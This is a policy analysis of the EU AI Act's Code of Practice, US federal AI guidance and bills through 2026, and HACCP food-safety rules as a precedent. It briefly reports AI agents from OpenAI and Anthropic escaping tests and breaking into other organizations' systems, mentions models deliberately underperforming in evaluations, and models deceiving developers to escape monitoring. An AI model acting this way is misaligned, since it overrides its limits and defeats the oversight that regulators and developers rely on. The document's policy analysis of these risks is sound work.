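The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets binding duties, and the Code of Practice gives detailed instructions for meeting them. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

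The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and others, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

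Developers must obey the Act whether or not they choose to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that those that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. CSET calls this a presumption of conformity. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more cautious, stating that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

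### What a signatory promises

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers systemic risk. Signatories must write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The framework must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people.

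For each of these, the developer defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will reach a new tier.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows what a tier could look like. A model reaches METR's example tier for cyberattacks if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer would need security that stops most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR points out that the Code prescribes neither the tier nor the safeguards,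 and that these safeguards might not be enough.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify and analyze its risks and decide whether they are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may not develop, release or use the model until it finds the risks acceptable. California, New York and Illinois have no such rule. But each developer defines "acceptable" for itself, so how strict the rule is depends on the developer's criteria. CSET thinks setting the criteria in advance will stop developers from loosening them when a release is due. Developers can still revise the framework, but they must log how and why they changed it and send the new version to the AI Office.

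The rules for evaluations are more demanding. Testers must work at least as hard as a likely attacker to draw out a model's abilities, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must also test whether the safeguards hold when people try to defeat them. The developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

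The Code does not specify how large the safety margin should be or how often developers should run routine tests during development. This fits Anthropic's experience, since the company had abandoned its sixfold margin and three-month interval in October 2024, while the experts were drafting the Code. But the Code requires developers to update the report on their most capable models every six months, the interval Anthropic had just adopted for its evaluations. The chapter does not cite Anthropic as the source of either choice.

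If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, signatories must report the incident within two days. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt, so it appears to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials said fell outside SB 53.

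The public will see much less than the AI Office will. Developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticizes this limit because it restricts outside scrutiny. The limit also makes the Code less useful for sharing lessons, because legislators outside Europe, such as those in Illinois, cannot learn from reports that only European officials read.

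### How the drafters used company practice

The chairs of the drafting groups wrote in the third draft that "industry best practice" and developers' experience had informed their work. They received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 comments on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops that only model developers could attend. An article in Tech Policy Press, co-written by a representative of the Future of Life Institute, described the workshops as a frank exchange about whether the measures were feasible, and noted that civil society groups had no equivalent. Another article in Tech Policy Press accused the Commission of giving a few large American companies privileged access near the end.

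Companies that have run a safety framework know things about feasibility that drafters do not, so they may have passed on real lessons in the workshops. The workshops also gave them a chance to describe unwelcome measures as impractical. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each happened.

The drafters also used company practice to define terms in the Code. "Best practice" means what the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. "State of the art" means the leading research and methods that go beyond best practice, and the Code often requires it. If one company develops a better test, the others may have to match it without anyone rewriting the Code. But if all the leading developers relaxed their standards, "best practice" would become less strict too.

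In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, looked for company precedents for the Code's safety measures. They compared the measures with several published company frameworks and found a great deal of alignment, according to CSIS. The initiative was linked to the Code's drafting through its member Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI.

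CSET seems to disagree, describing the Code as going "far beyond current industry practices". Both views can be right if companies already did most of these things in a weaker form. The counts by METR and by Stelling and colleagues, each covering twelve company frameworks, support this reading.

| Measure in the Code | Precedent in the twelve frameworks |
| --- | --- |
| Protect model weights from theft | 11 include it |
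| Set capability thresholds | 9 include them |
| Hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready | 9 include it |
| Draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 include it |
| Let outside evaluators publish their findings, normally with a delay of no more than 30 business days | None promises to let evaluators write their reports without interference |

Both counts date from 2025, when drafts of the Code were already public, so companies may have taken some of these clauses from the drafts. That is unlikely for the most common clauses, because a year before the drafting began, Anthropic's first policy already included thresholds, security for model weights and a promise to pause.

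### The dispute over outside evaluators

In the first draft, signatories had to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as The Decoder reported. The third draft called for outside assessment both before and after release. The think tank interface, which supported the requirement, thought it was arguably the most contentious measure of the process.

An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sets out the objections. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but one of its recitals (explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) lets them choose internal or external testing. There were also few qualified evaluators and no accepted standards for judging them or their tests. A 2025 essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog likewise argues that the Act does not provide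 for outside evaluators before a model is released.

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors gives some support to this reply. The legal objection is reasonable, since a guide to existing duties should not create new ones. But a developer that thinks the Code goes too far can refuse to sign and comply with the Act in another way. The shortage of evaluators is a problem, and California's legislators worried about a similar shortage of auditors.

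The final version still requires outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

These exceptions resemble the industry submission's suggestions to encourage outside assessment only for models that add risk and only where qualified assessors are available. The submission also suggested excusing developers with enough in-house expertise, which the Code does not do. A company's newest flagship model will rarely qualify as similarly safe, because its benchmark scores would have to be about the same as or lower than the older model's.

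Developers must also give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators test the model itself, whereas Illinois's auditors will check whether a company followed its own framework. If the AI Office collects their results, it could compare companies in a way the voluntary frameworks never allowed.

### How much the Code borrowed

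The Code takes more from company frameworks than the American state laws do.

| Level of borrowing | The Code of Practice |
| --- | --- |
| Form | Borrowed in full |
| List of contents | Borrowed and extended, including the promise not to proceed if risks are unacceptable |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers required, but each developer sets the levels |
| Required safeguards | Detailed for security; only examples for preventing misuse |

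The security rules are the most specific. A developer must protect its unreleased models against a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It must encrypt the weights, keep a register of every copy, and check at least every six months who has access. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. In the February talk *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio (2025) described the moderate level of security as a compromise until regulators could feasibly enforce a higher one.

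Computer security was already an established field, and the Code mentions the RAND guidelines that developers were using. The drafters therefore had the least need to see security safeguards tried in voluntary frameworks first, and these were the safeguards they were most willing to prescribe.

The Code is less specific about misuse. It lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a safeguard but, like SB 53, does not require them, even though Anthropic had been using such filters against weapons requests for two months when the Code came out.

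### Who signed and what changed

About 26 companies signed at first, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small companies that may never build a model with systemic risk. The Code's chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers.

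xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign at all. It complained that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav reported. The Commission's list includes no Chinese developer of frontier models. Mistral's signature is interesting because the company had promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit and never published one. If it has a model that the safety chapter covers, it must now write one, though perhaps only the AI Office will read it in full.

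The Code also influenced companies in turn. METR based its template mainly on the Code and secondarily on the common elements of company frameworks, and in November 2025 it added material from SB 53. A developer that uses the template will therefore organize its framework around European requirements that partly came from earlier frameworks. METR does not recommend the resulting framework as the best policy a company could write if no law applied.

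The template is only indirect evidence of what companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for legal compliance, so the Code may shape those documents without changing the companies' voluntary policies. Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but as a signatory to the Code it had still agreed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. That commitment leaves more room for judgement than the promise Anthropic removed, but Anthropic cannot remove it by editing its own policy.

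### Whether the rules spread from Brussels

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules to the rest of the world the "Brussels effect". American laws that resemble the Code could be an example, but CSIS doubts that they are. It argues that between late 2023 and 2025, companies and governments shaped each other's rules through many of the same people.

Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and started work on the Code shortly after the governor vetoed the bill. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency rules and co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Ziosi, the Code's vice-chair from Oxford, later led the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53. The same few companies and many of the same advocacy groups commented on rules in both Europe and the United States. Some of these groups shared funders.

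The dates mostly support CSIS. Anthropic published its first framework nine months before the EU enacted the AI Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold that most of the state bills still use, and CSIS says EU negotiators treated it as a benchmark. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Wiener's expanded SB 53 is dated two days before the Commission published the Code.

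Legislators could still have copied the drafts, which had been public for months. But the American laws would then probably contain more of the Code's distinctive provisions, such as its rules on manipulation or on outside evaluations of models. Most of what the laws share with the Code was already in company frameworks.

The EU may have more influence on companies than on legislators. CSET argues that training a frontier model costs too much for a developer to build a separate one for Europe, so people outside Europe may benefit from the tests and safeguards that European rules require.

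CSIS has a reason to prefer its explanation, since it wants Congress to build on the state laws and urges the government not to see them as imports from Europe. But if CSIS is right, the agreement between Europe and the American states is no more independent than the agreement among the states.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 for models released after the duties began a year earlier. For older models, enforcement begins in August 2027. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

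The office's first targets were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. It found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

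By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal question is whether the Act, which exempts research, applies to such tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, support the broader reading. They say that developers must assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life cycle, which begins when its main training run starts. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to manage risks during development when they signed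 the Code. But the Code is voluntary and the fines are for breaking the Act, so if the exemption covers these tests, the companies may not be fined for breaking that promise.

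## United States federal guidance and bills

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Federal agencies have issued voluntary guidelines and tested some models by agreement with their developers. As late as March 2026, the White House wanted a light federal law that would override state laws. Its position shifted that spring, after Anthropic built a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself. By December, members of Congress had drafted bills that go well beyond the company frameworks.

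### NIST's draft guidelines on misuse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, came closest to producing a federal version of a company framework. Its AI Safety Institute published a first draft of its AI 800-1 guidelines in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has seven objectives, each with a counterpart in company practice.

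| NIST's objective | Similar company practice |
| --- | --- |
| "Identify potential misuse risk" | Describing dangerous abilities in advance, as 9 of 12 frameworks do with capability thresholds |
| "Plan to manage misuse risk" | The framework itself |
| "Protect the model from unauthorized access" | Security for model weights, in 11 of 12 |
| Measure the risk of deploying a model | Evaluations |
| "Mitigate misuse risk before deployments" | Deployment safeguards, in all 12 |
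| "Monitor and respond to misuse" | Anthropic's scans of conversations and patches for jailbreaks |
| "Disclose misuse risk management practices" | Published frameworks and reports on each model |

The resemblance does not prove that NIST copied the companies. NIST wrote the guidelines to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it credits no company in its list of objectives. The order described one kind of dangerous model as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the wording of several company thresholds. Like the companies, NIST left the details open, letting developers meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. In the draft, NIST also counts only the risk that a model adds to what already exists, as Meta and Google DeepMind do in their frameworks.

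NIST also listed the difficulties, warning that cheap, easy tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Thirteen months later, Anthropic described being stuck in this position, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's trial added evidence that the problem arises with real models and can last for many months, but a legislator who had read NIST's draft could have planned in early 2025 for inconclusive tests.

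In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind NIST's draft guide on the misuse risks of dual-use AI models. NIST took comments on the draft until March 2025. In a March 2026 note added to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) reported that the draft was still an active project as of August 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

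In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS sees the new name as part of a wider move away from the word "safety", which also led Britain to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

CAISI continued testing models after its name changed. The center had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, and in spring 2026 it signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies take part voluntarily, and no law lets CAISI stop a release based on the results.

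These agreements could provide consistent comparisons, which the frameworks lack, because one team can run the same tests on five companies' models. The team could find out, for example, why Google DeepMind and Anthropic reached different conclusions about their models' biological risks. Legislators and other developers would learn the reason only if CAISI published comparable results.

CAISI also has no firm basis in law. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Like many other AI bills, it stalled after clearing committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

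### What Mythos changed

Before April 2026, the administration mostly treated state AI laws as the problem. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with "onerous" rules, though it also called for the government to lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. In 2025, Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

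Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted who could use it, because the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the change in the policy debate remarkable, because officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks.

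The order that followed was much weaker than Hassett's remark had suggested. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, while some in the industry wanted 14. The White House abruptly postponed the order after inviting AI executives to a signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, with the period cut to 30 days.

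Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its new model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

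The order cites no company framework, but early access for trusted partners closely resembles what Anthropic had just done with Mythos. If the White House copied anything, it copied a precaution that Anthropic had developed for one model, outside its framework.

The NSA's threshold is also the first in this account that a government sets for itself. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will learn very little from it. A developer may learn that its model exceeds the threshold, but rival companies and state legislators will not be able to check whether the threshold is set at a sensible level.

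The government used mandatory controls as well as cooperation. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS concludes that the administration still opposed regulation but had found a limit to its opposition.

Anthropic's findings therefore reached policymakers quickly. They concerned how dangerous a model could be, so they gave the White House a reason to act but did not show which safeguards would work.

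### A new round of voluntary pledges

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls, and concludes that the country will stick with self-regulation.

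On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the White House's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

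Illinois made annual audits compulsory in July, and the companies promised audits two months later. This reverses the order in the testbed argument, where voluntary commitments come before law. The pledge could still be a useful trial because Illinois's requirement does not start until January 2028. A year of voluntary audits could show whether there are enough competent auditors, how much access they need and whether they find anything, but only if someone publishes what the auditors were allowed to see as well as what they concluded.

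### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on the day Trump signed the order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary, reproduces much of the text. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism". It argued that the states had tested the ideas, and that Congress should now adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override the states on the same risks.

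OpenAI drew explicitly on company frameworks in its proposal for a federal system. It wrote that companies should "publish public frontier safety frameworks and transparency reports", and it listed the White House commitments and CAISI's testing agreements among the system's "building blocks". It went further than the states by proposing that CAISI evaluate every covered model before release. But under the proposal CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model before the tests were finished.

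Khan thinks Congress could enact the transparency rules soonest, because the companies' frameworks and reports already serve as templates. The evaluations are much further off because there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, or even for testing for cyber and biological risks. After nearly three years of voluntary frameworks, Congress would still have to fund the development of these tests.

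OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop those tests with the companies, which have the models and much of the expertise. This would be faster than CAISI working alone, but it would also give the companies influence over the standard they have to meet. Khan points out that the government could hire the experts itself.

Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill looked considerably weaker than the framework. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates thought the main bill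 already before Congress was stronger. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A court hearing protects a company from an arbitrary official. However, Anthropic's experience counts against the bill's burden of proof, because under that standard the government would have had no case for blocking the model that led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards.

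### From the Great American AI Act to three rival bills

The first serious bill came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, relied heavily on California law. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office defines "frontier AI framework", "large frontier developer" and "critical safety incident", all terms from California's SB 53. The draft required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and provided for independent verification organizations to check developers' work.

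Some definitions were better than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a critical safety incident did not have to cause death, injury or loss of property, so the break-in at Hugging Face would have been more likely to count as one. But the definition left out cases where a model deceives its developers to escape monitoring.

Most of the argument was about preemption, the overriding of state law. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the block could cover all three state frontier laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought the preemption, as written, made it worse than nothing.

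Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint could leave developers subject to neither state nor federal rules for a time, a danger that applies to any bill of this kind. Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but federal tests and a supply of qualified auditors may take years to develop. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It kept the public frameworks and added an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verification organizations. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office. A 30-day breach could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commerce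 Department could also suspend the development or deployment of a model in some circumstances. Preemption was narrower than in the draft, but federal rules would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, named agents "escaping secure testing environments" as a risk that federal standards must address. Her outline, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have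 NIST write measurable standards and bar the release of a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. These lawmakers were learning from failed safeguards, as they should under the testbed argument, but the failure became public because another company was the victim.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table lists them alongside the other proposals.

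| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | How the government could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act in July | Not its main tool; it relied on frameworks and outside verification |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A company proposal | It could not; CAISI would only evaluate |
| Cantwell's framework | An outline of principles | No release without a successful audit |
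| Anthropic's bill | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes | By proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined it | An order against a dangerous model, after private verifiers have checked it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy | By blocking release, or by an emergency order to halt |

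The July version of FRONTIER was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Tools that no developer has tried

The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint are built on published frameworks. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts depend much more on tools that have not been tried voluntarily. No developer has given a government the right to veto a release, and few companies would volunteer for that. Voluntary policies can only test what companies are willing to do, so the lack of a trial is weak evidence against requiring government approval before release.

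CAISI's voluntary agreements can show how long a government evaluation takes and whether officials find things the company missed. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does, even though the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The nearest precedent is the investigation of OpenAI's agents by METR and Redwood Research, who had to accept limits on what they examined. An evaluator with legal authority would not need to accept such limits. The other two bills rely on private verifiers. Khan, discussing OpenAI's similar plan for private assessors, argues that a government team could be faster to set up and more independent, with only about five frontier developers to cover.

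SAFE would also let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Anthropic struggled to define even its own threshold for the speed of AI progress. CAISI would face the same problem, and a company could challenge its definition in court.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If it became law in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. CAISI would probably need much of that time because so few agreed tests exist. The emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

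### How much Washington borrowed

| Document | Form | List of contents | Thresholds | Required safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's AI 800-1 draft | A similar plan, but voluntary | Mostly the same subjects | None fixed; left to developers | None; it offers examples |
| June 2026 order | Not borrowed | Testing before release, for cyber abilities only | Set by the NSA with its own classified tests | None; early access for trusted partners is optional |
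| FRONTIER Act | Borrowed in full in the July text | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports, largely as in SB 53 | No binding federal standard | No binding federal standard |
| MONITOR Act | A license is the central duty | Evaluations, by outside verifiers | Decided through federal approval | Decided through federal approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal standards are the central duty | Evaluations, with limits on growth and human oversight added | Left for the government to set | Left for the government to set |

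The stricter bills would reach the last two levels by giving an agency the power to write thresholds and safeguards later. None of them adopts a tested number or safeguard from a company. This approach is sensible when the tests are immature, and it leaves room for an agency to adopt whatever companies learn. But members of Congress can vote for a strict law without knowing how strict it will be, because CAISI or another office has yet to write the standards that will determine this.

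## Hazard control plans in food safety (HACCP)

Between 1995 and 2001, US regulators began to require seafood, meat and juice companies to write and follow their own safety plans, much as California's SB 53 now requires of AI developers. The plans use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which started as one company's voluntary practice. Pillsbury, a flour and baking company, developed it from 1959 onward with NASA and the US Army to make food for astronauts.

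The usual way to check food was to test the finished product. NASA would have had to test almost everything it made, leaving little to eat, according to the Niche Meat Processor Assistance Network's *HACCP*. If one pack in 1,000 is contaminated and each test destroys a pack, a company must destroy about 3,000 packs to have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one. Pillsbury instead controlled the steps in production where food could become unsafe.

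### How a plan works

*HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by the federal advisory committee NACMCF, sets out the seven principles in their current form. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the meat inspection agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), publishes sample plans for various products, such as its *HACCP Model for Full Cooked-Not Shelf Stable Roast Beef*. The table shows a simplified plan for roast beef, with example numbers.

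| Principle | In the roast beef plan |
| --- | --- |
| Analyze the hazards | Salmonella on the raw beef could survive cooking |
| Find the critical control points | The oven, where heat kills the bacteria |
| Set critical limits | The center of the roast must stay at 145°F or above for at least four minutes |
| Monitor | A worker reads a temperature probe in the thickest roast of each batch |
| Correct failures | If a batch reaches only 141°F, the plant cooks it longer or destroys it, and finds out why the oven ran cold |
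| Verify | A supervisor checks the probes against a reference thermometer and reviews the readings |
| Keep records | The log shows each batch's times and temperatures, who took them, and any correction |

A full plan would also control chilling, because this kind of beef must stay refrigerated or frozen.

The critical limit is a number that a worker can read in seconds. Because microbiologists can measure how many bacteria survive at a given temperature, the plant learns more from the reading than it would from a laboratory test on a few slices. The plant writes and carries out the plan. FSIS's *HACCP Seven Principles* (2016) states that plants "assume full responsibility" for making safe products.

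### From space food to law

According to Food Quality & Safety, the system Pillsbury presented at a conference in 1971 had only three elements: identify the hazards, find the control points and monitor them. Other companies were slow to adopt it. That summer, canned soup caused fatal cases of botulism, and the canners' own trade association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations, as NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* recounts. The FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. The September 1972 course had 11 days of classes and 10 days of evaluating canneries, Food Safety Magazine reports, and the FDA published its canned food rules the next year.

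This is very close to what the testbed argument predicts. A company had used the method for about a decade and could show officials how it worked in a factory. Canning also suited the method, because enough heat destroys the spores that cause botulism.

More food companies adopted HACCP from the late 1970s, and the National Academy of Sciences endorsed it in 1985. The advisory committee published its first set of principles in 1989 and revised them in 1992 and 1997, according to Food Engineering (2017). By the early 1990s, then, experts broadly agreed on what a plan should contain and had long experience with processed food.

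They had much less experience with raw meat. Washing or steaming a carcass reduces the bacteria but doesn't eliminate them. *The outbreak that changed meat and poultry inspection systems worldwide* (Murano, Cross and Riggs, 2018) describes how slowly the industry was moving. Cross, who then ran FSIS, spent 1992 preparing a "War on Pathogens" plan that included HACCP, but President Bush lost the election before he could approve it.

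In January 1993, hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected more than 600 people with *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of bacteria. Four children died. The new agriculture secretary, Mike Espy, asked Cross how many plants were voluntarily using HACCP on raw products. At most 300 of more than 7,000 were, or about 4 percent. Cross recommended making HACCP compulsory at every plant, although he knew that neither the USDA nor the industry was ready. The USDA decided to do so in May 1993 and issued the final rule in 1996.

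The outbreak gave officials the political support they had lacked and drew attention to a little-known hazard, but it provided no evidence that HACCP would work in slaughterhouses. According to the Economic Research Service, a USDA agency, investigators also suspected that restaurant staff had cooked burgers below Washington State's minimum of 155°F. A slaughterhouse's HACCP plan does not control how restaurants cook meat.

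In addition to relying on company plans to control the new hazard, FSIS declared *E. coli* O157:H7 an adulterant in raw ground beef in 1994, which made it illegal to sell beef found to contain it. The meat industry invested heavily in reducing the pathogen over the next decade, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2015).

The FDA's 1995 seafood rule showed that lessons from canned and cooked food do not always apply to other foods. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which opposes requiring HACCP across the food industry, argues that the rule failed for oysters eaten raw because no step in production removed the contamination. It reports that oyster illnesses had nearly doubled by 2011. The increase does not prove that seafood plans were useless.

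Juice was more like canned food because processors can heat it. According to Buzby and Crutchfield, a 1996 outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 led to a record $1.5 million fine for the producer and a proposed FDA rule in 1998. The FDA issued the final rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)*, in 2001.

### Contamination and illness after the rules

FSIS found less Salmonella on meat after HACCP plans became compulsory. From 1998 to 2000, 10.2 percent of its broiler chicken samples tested positive, compared with 20 percent in surveys before the rule, Restaurant Business reported. The rate for hogs fell from 8.7 to 7.0 percent. The combined rate for all seven products FSIS tested fell from 10.65 percent in 1998 to 3.8 percent in 2003, according to CIDRAP News' *USDA finding Salmonella less often in meat*.

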